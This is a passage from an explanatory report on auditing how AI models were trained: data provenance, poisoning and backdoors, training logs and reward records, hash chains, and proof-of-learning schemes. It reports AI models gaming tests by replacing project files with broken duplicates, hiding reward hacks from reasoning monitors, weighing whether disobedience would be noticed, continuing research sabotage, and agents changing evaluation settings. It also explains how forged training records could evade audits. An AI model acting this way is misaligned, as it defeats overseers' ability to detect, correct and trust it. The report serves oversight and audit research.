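Subtracting the second average removes dataset-wide patterns, such as those that arise because preferred answers tend to be longer. A large positive Δ suggests that, on this kind of material, training will make the model do more of whatever the features represent.

Bhalla and colleagues tested this on Dolci, the preference data from Olmo 3, by using it to train a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Their predictions for the whole dataset accounted for 90% of the variation in how the model's features changed, compared with 58% for predictions about particular kinds of prompt. The second figure is probably lower because some kinds of prompt make up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model much.

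The analysis also uncovered faults in the data. Some preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, and after training the model refused fewer harmful requests. Other parts of the data taught it to flatter people who proposed speculative physics, or to add web links to answers on sensitive subjects. The researchers checked the links by hand and found that almost all were invented. These faults seem to have been accidental, so the method can find problems that an auditor would not have known to test for.

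It is less clear how well this kind of analysis would find disguised poison. Bhalla and colleagues poisoned some data, for example to make a model bring up goblins, but they used it to test remedies for a trait they already knew about. Draganov and colleagues consider the analysis a promising defence against attacks like theirs. A faint signal across thousands of examples should be easier to detect in the whole dataset than in any one example. But their word-frequency check failed even though it also compared whole datasets.

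### Why the origin can matter more than the text

A provenance record is useful even when the text looks harmless. All of the poisoned answers in Phantom Transfer came from one model following a single instruction to admire the target. If the record included that instruction, an auditor could read it in a few seconds instead of studying 52,000 answers. A careful attacker would leave the instruction out, but an accurate record of suppliers would still show that most of the fine-tuning data came from one source, which Phantom Transfer seems to require.

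The developer could then discard that supplier's data or test it separately. To test it, an auditor could fine-tune a trial copy of the model on only that supplier's examples, so that clean data from elsewhere doesn't dilute any poison, and then question the copy. Draganov and colleagues found that direct questions exposed their simple attack when all the training data was poisoned, though they did not propose testing a supplier's data this way. The test would probably miss a backdoor unless the auditor guessed the trigger.

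When poisoned documents come from the open web, source records are most useful after someone has found the first one. If the other 249 came from the same website or user account, the auditor can look them up instead of reading millions of pages. An attacker can make this harder by spreading the documents over many sites, though that takes more work.

Even a reputable source can contain poisoned text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. Someone might insert poisoned text into an article just before a developer copies it, and a volunteer editor might remove it an hour later. An auditor with only the web address would then find a clean page, but the collection time and the hash would identify the version that the model trained on.

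Provenance records are also not enough for synthetic data, since a record can correctly name the model that generated the data even if someone tampered with that model. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining these records with checks on the dataset and audits of the trained model.

Records are weakest for data that the developer bought. China's *Basic Safety Requirements* forbid developers to use commercial data unless the seller can provide commitments about the data's source, quality and safety, along with supporting material. An assessor checks at least 10% of the transaction records for a contract and these documents. The commitments give the auditor someone to hold responsible, but a dishonest seller can sign a false one. Banerjee and Aarne would prefer records that let a buyer independently verify the data's history, but they say methods for this still need research.

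## Reading training logs, reward records and checkpoints

A model trained on clean data can still behave badly. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it writes itself, so a faulty reward function can give it a hidden objective that nobody could find by reading the datasets. To learn how this happened, an auditor needs the records of the training run.

### What to ask for

| Item | What it can show | What it can miss |
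|---|---|---|
| Versions of the code and settings | Which data, learning rate and grader the developer chose, and when they changed | Whether the run really used that version |
| Loss curve | The length of the run, restarts, changes in the type of data | A few poisoned documents |
| Reward functions and instructions to AI graders | What the developer meant to reward | What the model did to get the reward |
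| Saved answers with their scores | Cheating, and when it spread | Anything in answers that nobody saved |
| Checkpoints | How the model behaved earlier in training | Changes between two checkpoints |
| Approvals and access records | Who made or allowed a change | Whether that person understood its effect |

A *loss curve* plots the model's prediction error against the training step. An auditor can check whether the curve ends at the step that supposedly produced the released weights. The curve tends to jump when the developer restarts a run or changes the type of training text. A change of text has this effect because some types are easier to predict than others, as program code is easier than conversation.

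The model's average error during training is nearly useless for finding poisoned data. In the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. Even if the error on each of those tokens were 10 nats above normal, the average would rise by only 0.000016 nats, far less than it varies between ordinary batches.

To audit the reward, the auditor needs the scoring code. If another AI model did the grading, the auditor also needs the grader's instructions and an exact account of the text it received. The text given to the grader is easy to overlook, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all made mistakes with it.

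The saved answers are probably the most useful item in the table, but a developer may not have kept them. Storage cost is a poor reason not to, since a million answers of 10,000 tokens each, about the average length for Olmo 3, would take up roughly 40 gigabytes. Each answer should come with its score, the training step and the version of the reward function, because an answer without its score does not show what the training encouraged.

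### Cheating that appears during training

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the task the developer had in mind. The Decoder describes a model in OpenAI's 2025 research that was supposed to repair a software project, but instead replaced 19 of the project's files with non-functional duplicates until all the tests passed. The researchers also found two ways of cheating that affected nearly all the training environments, and had to fix the weaknesses by hand.

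Cheating like this looks like progress on a graph of average reward, so an auditor needs a second measure that the training did not reward. Suppose the average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.70 during a run, but the share of saved answers that pass a fresh set of tests rises only from 0.40 to 0.45. Most of the apparent improvement is then suspect, and the auditor can read the answers that earned high rewards but failed the tests to find out what the model was doing.

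Someone with only the finished model would have to think of a task that provokes the same cheating. The training samples already contain such tasks, and they also show the cheating while it is still rare. But reading the samples takes a lot of work. *CoT Monitoring*, the OpenAI paper behind these findings, calls manual monitoring the only general strategy against reward hacking so far, and says it is unlikely to scale as models' actions become more complex. It proposes having another AI model read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

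Samples can also contain early signs of a model's broader concern with being graded. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) discusses models that reason about how people are testing or supervising them. In one example OpenAI published, a model told not to write code considered doing so anyway, wondered whether anyone could tell, and decided to obey because it thought someone probably could. A tester who saw only the final answer would have recorded that the model follows instructions.

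### Traits that spread with the reward

A model can also acquire a habit that the reward function never mentions. If flattering answers happen to score better than others, perhaps because the same answers are also clearer, training will make flattery more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. The predicted change is proportional to the covariance between the trait and the reward. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance is

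p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

where p is the share of answers with the trait, r₁ is their average reward, and r₀ is the average reward of the others. If 10% of answers are flattering and they score 0.8 on average against 0.5 for the rest, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027. Once half of the answers are flattering, it is 0.075, so flattery spreads almost three times as fast.

The researchers first tested the equation on a simple table of probabilities, which they trained with a standard reinforcement learning method. They kept the reward function the same and varied only how common the trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good answers. Traits that correlated positively with the reward became more common, those that correlated negatively became rarer, and the equation closely matched these changes. A trait that no answer displayed at the start could not spread.

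Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training pipelines. These methods are useful to auditors because they need only saved answers and their scores. An auditor could choose a trait years after the run and still work out whether the reward had favoured it. But somebody has to think of the trait first, and an auditor can't tell from a correlation in the samples whether the developer wanted the trait.

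### Google's penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run. The run did not contribute to any production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the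 end.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and the total rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features. This is a rough assumption, because a suspicious feature is not always a shortcut.

| | Start of the run | End of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On this estimate, shortcuts the model didn't mention quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by about 10%. Suspicious words fell by much more, 61%, perhaps because the model used fewer or different words for the shortcuts it still mentioned. A monitor that counted those words would have reported a big improvement even though the model was cheating more.

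An auditor who had only the final model would have reached a conclusion that depended on the test. One who searched the model's reasoning for suspicious words would have found few, and might have called the model fairly honest. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reports research on the same weakness, that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A more careful auditor who also checked the solutions would have discovered that the model had cheated and had not mentioned a third of it. But this auditor would have had no reason to think that the developer's penalty had caused the silence, because some models just write less about what they are doing.

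The training records show the cause, since they include the misdirected penalty and the trend over the run. Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of that run as at the start. Two runs are not many, but the comparison makes it much harder to attribute the change to reinforcement learning in general.

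Keeping the reasoning away from the grader may not be enough either. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in toy environments that penalised models only for their final output. When the penalty was for mentioning a certain form of cheating, the models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too.

Another common setting, the *KL penalty*, can have a similar effect. It discourages a model from drifting too far from its starting version. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeats, with open models, an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on whether models that learn to cheat in training also misbehave elsewhere. The open models sometimes did, but not consistently across tests. When the researchers added a KL penalty, the model still learned to cheat, but wrote reasoning in which it seemed to be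 solving the problem properly. An auditor should therefore check all the penalties in the settings file before relying on samples of a model's reasoning.

### Similar errors at OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made a similar mistake in training some of its released models. During some of its reinforcement learning, the AI graders whose scores fed into the reward could read the reasoning of the models being trained. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on a community website, the affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models, and OpenAI has since corrected the rewards and expanded the automated system that detects such errors.

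OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The company still expects that enough grading of the reasoning would make it less informative, and its policy is to avoid such grading.

OpenAI asked three outside organisations, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, to review the matter. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The review is a useful precedent, but Redwood assessed OpenAI's own analysis, which is less than a full audit of the training records.

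Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the system judging it in about 8% of training episodes. This was at least the second independent incident of its kind at Anthropic. Redwood argues that such failures would be dangerous with more powerful systems, and that developers need better processes as human supervisors try to keep up with a growing amount of AI work.

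The OpenAI case is good evidence for process audits, because the finished models apparently had no conspicuous flaws. The company's own researchers looked for an effect and found no clear one, so an outside tester who didn't know about the error would almost certainly not have discovered it. Someone who checked which text went to the graders could have found the error without running the models. But OpenAI had to study how the models behaved to establish that the harm was small, which it could not have done from the training records.

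### Dating a behaviour with checkpoints

An auditor who has found a suspicious behaviour in the finished model can run the same test on earlier checkpoints to find out when it began. Suppose a developer saved 100 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps. The auditor tests the middle one, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. Seven tests are enough to narrow the change down to a stretch of 1,000 steps, and the auditor can then look up which data, settings and rewards were in use. If the behaviour comes and goes instead of staying once it appears, this shortcut doesn't work and the auditor has to test every checkpoint.

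AISI compared two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. It started the model partway through a task in which the model had supposedly already taken small actions to compromise research. The earlier checkpoint continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. Training between the two checkpoints apparently reduced the problem, although an auditor can't tell from two checkpoints alone which part of the training did so. An auditor would also have to run about 530 cases on each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12% to 7%.

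Intermediate checkpoints are especially useful when later training hides a behaviour. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* followed a model through reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities. The environment gave the model direct instructions and hints about what would earn a reward, and the model increasingly followed the hints as training continued. The post quotes a tentative suggestion that later safety training might remove this tendency or only mask it, and that further reinforcement learning would probably bring it back. A checkpoint from just before the safety training would show the tendency most clearly, but the finished model might behave well until somebody trained it further.

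Gaps between checkpoints limit what an auditor can learn. If each training step multiplies the odds of a trait by 1.01, the trait can go from 1% of answers to 99% in about 920 steps. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, as in Ai2's Olmicro release, the auditor could find almost no sign of the trait in one checkpoint and see it in nearly every answer from the next. A model could also learn a behaviour and lose it between checkpoints. To study these changes, the auditor would depend on answers saved during training, or on enough records to re-run the missing steps.

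A developer also chooses which checkpoints to keep. It could delete those that reflect badly on it before an audit and say they were removed in a routine clean-up. If it had published a hash of each checkpoint on the day it was saved, the auditor would at least know how many there should be.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Logs are easier to falsify than weights, because anyone who can edit a text file can change a date or a name. Developers can make later changes detectable by linking the entries with hashes. Take a log with four entries:

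| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| e₁ | 09:00, Lee starts the run with reward version 6 |
| e₂ | 11:30, the system saves a checkpoint |
| e₃ | 14:10, Khan switches the run to reward version 7 |
| e₄ | 18:00, the system saves a checkpoint |

In a *hash chain*, the hash for each entry also covers the previous hash. Writing H for the hash formula and starting from a fixed word, the system calculates

c₁ = H("GENESIS", e₁)
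c₂ = H(c₁, e₂)
c₃ = H(c₂, e₃)
c₄ = H(c₃, e₄)

If Khan later changes "version 7" to "version 6" in e₃, an auditor who recalculates c₃ gets a different result from the one in the log. If Khan replaces c₃ as well, the mismatch moves to c₄. But Khan can also replace c₄, since the formula is public, and then the chain is consistent again. The developer therefore has to put the latest hash somewhere Khan can't change it, for example by sending it to the auditor every evening. An outside copy of c₄ also lets the auditor detect the deletion of the last entry, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

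A *Merkle tree* combines the same entries in pairs. The system hashes each entry separately to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, and then calculates

a = H(h₁, h₂)
b = H(h₃, h₄)
root = H(a, b)

and publishes only the root. To prove that e₃ was in the log, the developer gives the auditor e₃, h₄ and a. The auditor calculates h₃ from e₃, then b, then the root, and compares it with the published one. The other entries stay private, provided that each includes a random string to prevent guessing. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. It shows that an entry is in the log, though, and not that the developer has handed over every relevant one. An auditor who wants to know how often the reward changed still needs to see the whole log, or at least every entry of that type.

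### Audit trails and signed training records

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a log designed around a hash chain. Training software automatically adds an entry when a run starts, finishes an epoch (a full pass through the data) or saves a checkpoint. Each of these entries includes the code version, dataset version and settings. People add entries for decisions, such as approving a dataset or waiving a normal safety control, and must give their name, their reasons and the scope of the decision. Every entry has the same basic fields, including the time, the person or program responsible, and the model and dataset identifiers.

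Decisions are the information most often missing from ordinary engineering logs. If logs used a common set of fields, an auditor could select all the entries for one model and see, for example, that Khan changed the reward at 14:10, who approved the change, and whether the approval came first. Organisations can also agree on rules, such as requiring a logged approval before any high-risk model goes into use. When a company can't share its full records, it can publish a signed reference to an entry with a few harmless details, so that another company's auditor can check the link to that entry.

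Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version in Python that attaches to a widely used training library with a few lines of code. Its checking program recalculates the chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match. They suggest stronger versions with digital signatures for each writer and an outside timestamping service. They also note that an audit trail shows the order of events but not their causes. In the example, the trail would place the reward change between two checkpoints, but the auditor would have to test both checkpoints to see whether the model had changed.

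*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) goes further by taking the record-keeping away from the developer. The system produces an *AI bill of materials*, a list of everything that went into a model. A developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings to a separate training platform, which runs the training and hashes the inputs, the finished model, the measurements and the logs. The platform then signs an *attestation*, a statement that this computation ran on these inputs, which anyone can check with the platform's public key. In the researchers' tests, the system reliably detected unauthorised changes to these files and slowed training very little.

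The arrangement works only because developers can't run their own code on the platform, where they might use it to falsify the record as it was being made. The current version, a proof of concept, therefore accepts only a few approved types of training, for models that classify items or predict numbers from tables and images. A company training a leading language model writes much of its own training code and would find this very restrictive. Everyone also has to trust whoever runs the platform, and the researchers suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could support the platform.

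Even an accurate platform starts recording only when the files arrive. If the developer has already poisoned the dataset, the attestation will correctly identify which dataset was used but won't show that it was poisoned. If the starting model has been through an undisclosed stage of training, the platform will record the model's hash but nothing about its earlier training.

Hash chains and Merkle trees can't show whether an entry was true when it was written. Khan could have entered "version 6" at 14:10 while switching to version 7. Automatic logging makes this harder, but only if the people and programs that change a run can't also control what the software records. AI agents need the same restrictions as employees, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when some of its agents changed evaluation settings on the company's research computers.

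Missing entries are even harder to detect. If an employee runs an extra round of fine-tuning on machines with logging switched off, the log has no entry for it and every hash still matches. To catch this, an auditor has to compare the log with something the employee did not control, such as the usage records of the company that supplied the chips.

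## Checking that the declared training run produced the model

A training log can be complete and accurate but describe a different model from the one released. Suppose a developer trains a model twice, once on clean data and once on the same data plus some poisoned documents. The developer releases the second model but gives the auditor the records of the first. The hashes in those records match, the documents are harmless, and the checkpoints came from a real training run. Comparing the last checkpoint with the released weights would reveal the mismatch, unless the developer has replaced that checkpoint with the released weights. The auditor would then have to check whether the declared training leads from the earlier checkpoints to the released weights.

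The most thorough check would be to repeat the training. For Olmo 3.1, pretraining alone would take 1,024 chips about five weeks, and the new weights would still differ from the old ones because of rounding. Researchers have therefore looked for checks that need much less computation than the original run and can distinguish differences caused by rounding from those caused by fraud.

### Proof-of-learning

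Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed re-running only parts of the training. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove who had trained it, and a company that farms out training to other people's computers to be able to check the work. During training, the developer does the following:

1. It starts from random weights drawn in a declared way, or from an existing model that has a proof of its own.
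2. At every step, it records which examples went into the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
3. It saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, for example after each pass through the data.
4. It encrypts the record so that only the auditor can read it, signs it and publishes it.

The auditor later checks the record:

1. A statistical test compares the starting weights with the declared random distribution.
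2. The auditor measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints, and picks the largest movements in each pass through the data.
3. For each of these stretches, or *segments*, the auditor loads the checkpoint at the start and repeats the training steps with the recorded examples and settings.
4. The segment passes if

‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ

where W is the developer's checkpoint at the end of the segment, W′ is the auditor's own result, and δ is a tolerance that the auditor set beforehand.

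Jia and colleagues chose the segments with the largest movements because honest training mostly proceeds in small ones, so a fabricated large movement should be easy to notice. If the data is private, the developer can reveal just the examples in those segments, and the auditor checks them against the hashes.

The tolerance is necessary because of rounding. If a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 0.004 to 1.00, it gets 1.00, and adding another 0.004 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers together first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Real chips keep more digits, but such differences still build up over many steps.

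Jia and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained for 78,000 steps. They repeated the training from the same starting weights with the data in the same order. The result was almost as far from the original as a separately trained model would be (0.955 times that distance). When they repeated one step at a time, the error was only 0.001. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced the full-run error from 0.955 to 0.569, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. They didn't help on a larger classifier. An auditor therefore has to re-run short segments and choose a δ larger than any honest error but smaller than the distance between unrelated models.

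### Forged transcripts

Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much work as training the model. Other researchers soon found easier ways, which *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) summarises. Some forgers exploit the tolerance. They invent a series of checkpoints that ends at the desired weights, then alter or reorder the training examples so that re-running a segment moves the weights towards the next invented checkpoint. The re-run only has to end within δ of that checkpoint.

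Other forgeries exploit weaknesses in the remaining checks. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, about seven training steps were enough for the test of the starting weights to detect that ResNet-20's weights were no longer random. But a forger can design starting weights that pass the test and are already close to the final model's weights. A forger can also falsify a modest share of the checkpoints and hope that the auditor, who has limited compute for re-running training, doesn't check them. This is easier if the auditor chooses segments by a fixed rule, because the forger can work out which ones will be checked.

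Jia and colleagues counted a forgery as successful only if it took less computation than honest training, but a developer hiding a backdoor planted in a poisoned stage may be willing to use more.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud wanted a way to verify a model's training data that no forger with realistic resources could fool. In their protocol, the developer hands over a *training transcript* containing the declared data, its order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.

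The protocol first stops the developer from freely choosing the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer hashes every training example, combines the hashes with a random number, and hashes the result to get a seed. A public formula turns this seed into the starting weights and the data order. Changing one character in one document changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the whole order. A forger therefore can't tailor an example to the weights the model will have when it reaches that example, because those weights depend on the finished dataset. The rule should also block the undetectable backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, in which the attacker tampers with the source of random numbers.

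Next, the auditor checks whether each checkpoint has memorised the right data. A language model briefly overfits to the text it has just trained on. For a document d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues measure this as

M(d, W) = (average error on held-out text) − (error on d)

where the held-out text is a part of the dataset that the seed sets aside. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d and then slowly decline. The auditor samples 1% of the documents in each segment and checks that their jumps come at the declared place. An invented checkpoint has no such jump.

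An auditor can also use the size of the jumps to estimate the most declared data the developer could have skipped. The auditor first finds the jump size that 10% of held-out texts fall below. About 10% of skipped documents should also fall below it, because the model didn't train on them either, but few documents that the model trained on should. If 5.5% of a segment's documents fall below it, the developer skipped at most about 5.5/10, or 55%, of the segment's documents.

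Finally, the auditor compares how far the weights moved in each segment with how far they moved in neighbouring segments, and looks for sudden changes in the error on held-out text. The auditor then re-runs the suspicious segments and a few random ones.

Choi and colleagues tested the protocol on two sets of language models. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. They also used the published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. In both experiments, memorisation of a segment was on average highest at the checkpoint straight after it. The effect was clearer in larger models and weakened towards the end of training, when a 1% sample no longer showed it reliably for the smallest Pythia model.

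They then simulated several kinds of deception with GPT-2:

| What the developer secretly did | What revealed it |
|---|---|
| Switched to a different run after the ninth checkpoint | A jump in the weights, and no memorisation of earlier segments |
| Spread such a jump over invented in-between checkpoints | No memorisation of the declared data |
| Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data | The estimate of skipped documents |
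| Added 50% more text of the same kind to one segment | An unusually large movement of the weights |
| Added 5% more data, all program code, to one segment | An unusually large movement of the weights |

The new checks add little computation because the auditor runs the model without training it, which takes about a third as much computation as training on the same data. The auditor needs the errors on four samples, each 1% the size of the training data, so the checks add 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3% of the original training computation. Re-running any of GPT-2's 18 training segments would add another 5.6% per segment.

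### Additions too small to notice

The memorisation check cannot detect secretly added data, because the auditor doesn't have the added documents and so can't test whether the model memorised them. In the experiments, it detected nothing even when the developer had added 50% more text. The auditor can still check how the weights moved, but Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would escape that check too. They say the protocol cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

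A backdoor needs far less data than their experiments added. They added 5% to a GPT-2 segment of about 490 million tokens, which is about 25 million tokens. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents totaling about 420,000 tokens, a sixtieth as much. Even if the auditor happened to re-run the right segment, so little text might change the model by less than the tolerance for rounding.

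The protocol also misses small direct changes to the weights, which an insider could use to insert a backdoor. A developer might hide larger additions by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it declared, which would make the weights move less, although Choi and colleagues did not test this. The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning either, because the model generates training data during the run, so nobody can hash it in advance. Many of the faults that auditors most want to explain arise at that stage.

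### Re-running segments at random

Suppose that k of a run's m segments are false, and the auditor re-runs s segments chosen at random. If a re-run always exposes a false segment, the chance of missing all of them is about

(1 − k/m)ˢ

With 1,000 segments and 50 re-runs, this gives:

| False segments | Chance of missing all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.5% |

If a tenth of the 1,000 segments are false, re-running 50 of them, or 5% of the training computation, will almost certainly find at least one. But if only one segment is false, the auditor would have to re-run 950 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Auditors can improve their odds a little by always including the final segments. A poisoner has most reason to act there, because further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor.

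Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, compared this formula with real training runs of tiny models (100,000 to 500,000 weights). In some runs, the developer had skipped the last part of the training and invented the records for it. The auditor re-ran 10 segments of 50 steps from each run.

| Invented share of the run | Predicted to pass, at most | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
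| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% comes from a group of 45 image classifiers, of which 22 passed. In 21 of these cases, the auditor had not drawn an invented segment. In the remaining case, the auditor had drawn a partly invented segment, but a loose tolerance let it pass. The developer had computed the first 35 steps and invented the other 15. The gap between the re-run's final weights and the declared weights was 0.58 times the distance the re-run had travelled, which was within the tolerance of 0.65. The tolerance for these classifiers had to be as high as 0.84 in some cases because the chips' results varied so much.

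Runs with poisoned labels never passed, because the poison affected every segment. But Nguyen and colleagues calculated that a developer who tampered with only one segment to plant a backdoor would be caught 1.5–12% of the time.

They also point out two weaknesses in the procedure. If the developer learns during training which segments the auditor will check, it can invent everything after the last checked segment. The choice should therefore depend on random numbers that nobody has until the developer has committed to the whole run. The procedure also does not require the segments to belong to the submitted model, so a developer could offer segments from one run and weights from another. Comparing hashes is enough to prevent this, by confirming that the weights at the end of each segment match those at the start of the next and that the final weights match the submitted model.

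The full procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, because the auditor also trains a reference model to learn what statistics to expect from honest training. Re-running the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds and accounted for most of the detection. The statistics did little to expose invented records, since a developer can copy them from a genuine run. The auditor also used the reference model to set the tolerance for the re-runs.

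### Removing the rounding differences

If a re-run matched the original to the last digit, the auditor could set the tolerance to zero, and a single added document would cause a mismatch. An exact match requires the chips to do every calculation in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) puts the training overhead of fixing the order at 1.6–8.2% for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 chips. The overhead is higher when developers split single layers across several chips, as they often do with large models. Existing settings that fix the order in such cases reduce the communication speed between chips by 64–89%.

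An auditor may also have different hardware from the developer. *OVIG* (2026) deals with companies that outsource fine-tuning to a provider they don't trust, and allows for differences in honest results between types of chip. Before the work starts, the company publishes the data, the settings and the boundary within which an honest result must stay. The boundary depends on how many steps an audit committee re-runs at a time. The scheme does not cover attacks on the *optimizer state*, the running averages that training software keeps alongside the weights.

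In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every training step and re-run a random 1% of them. A program running next to the training software records a hash of each batch, a hash of the optimizer state, and a fingerprint of the weights before and after the step. The fingerprint after one step must match the fingerprint before the next, so the developer can't insert an extra step between them. After recording a step's result, the program uses the record itself to determine whether to re-run that step. If so, it re-runs the step immediately on the same machine.

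To fingerprint billions of weights quickly, the program multiplies each table of weights θ by a fixed, narrow table Q and hashes the product θQ, which is much smaller than θ. Many changes to θ leave θQ the same, but Liu and Sharma prove that such changes can't be confined to a few weights. They also tried to alter a model's behaviour while preserving its fingerprint, and the check detected every altered version they report.

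Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On a 2-billion-weight model split across two chips, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The method suits split models best because the program can copy data while the chips communicate. It detected added data much more reliably than Choi and colleagues' statistical approach. Liu and Sharma call detection nearly certain for any realistic amount of poisoning, but they spread their simulated poison evenly over the run. If a developer put 250 poisoned documents into 250 different steps, the chance of escaping detection would be 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the developer put them all into one step, it would be 99%. A single GPT-2-sized batch could hold all 250, although one such step might not be enough to create a lasting backdoor.

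To tie the record to the finished model, the auditor calculates the fingerprint of the released weights and looks for it in the record. However, this check is only as reliable as the program that makes the record, which runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguised the program's code and assume that the developer can't imitate or modify it. That assumption may be safe enough for their main purpose, a public leaderboard of research models, but a large company with a strong motive could assign many engineers to reverse-engineer the program. Liu and Sharma also describe a slower version that uses cryptographic proofs instead of disguised code.

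### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. Ben hides them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them again. Ana tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. Her correct answers therefore convince Ben, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

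The developer first publishes commitments to the training data, the starting weights and the final weights. Software translates each training step into equations that hold only if the computer did the step correctly. The developer then proves that it has numbers that satisfy all the equations and match the commitments. The data and weights can stay secret. The auditor has to trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proof, but not the developer's account of the run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) adds that checking such proofs takes so little computation that people without the developer's chips can do it.

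The same commitments would let an auditor ask further questions about secret data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests the developer could calculate the answer privately and publish it with another proof. For example, an auditor could learn what share of the documents came from one supplier without seeing any of them.

An auditor has to check what each proof covers. The proof in *zkLLMPoT* shows that a committed set of weights reaches a stated score on given text. A model that had been through an undisclosed training stage could reach the same score, so an auditor can learn little about the model's history from this proof alone.

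Proofs of the training steps themselves exist, but mostly for small models or single steps:

| System | What it proved | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|
| VeriML | Training of a small classifier of handwritten digits | 16.7 seconds, against 1.5 for the training itself |
| zkDL | One step for a network with 10 million weights | Under a second |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step for a model with 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds |

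The first two results come from *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, and the third comes from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. VeriLoRA applies to a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Even so, proving 10,000 steps one after another at that speed would take 29 days. Baker and colleagues, cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, estimate that the overhead for training a leading model would be about 500,000 times the original computation. With that overhead, a five-week run would take almost 50,000 years on the same chips.

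These systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips did. The cryptography works with exact whole numbers, so the systems approximate the chips' rounded arithmetic. Rounding differences grow over a long run, so a proof about the approximation does not establish that the real run produced the released weights.

### A proposal for the largest models

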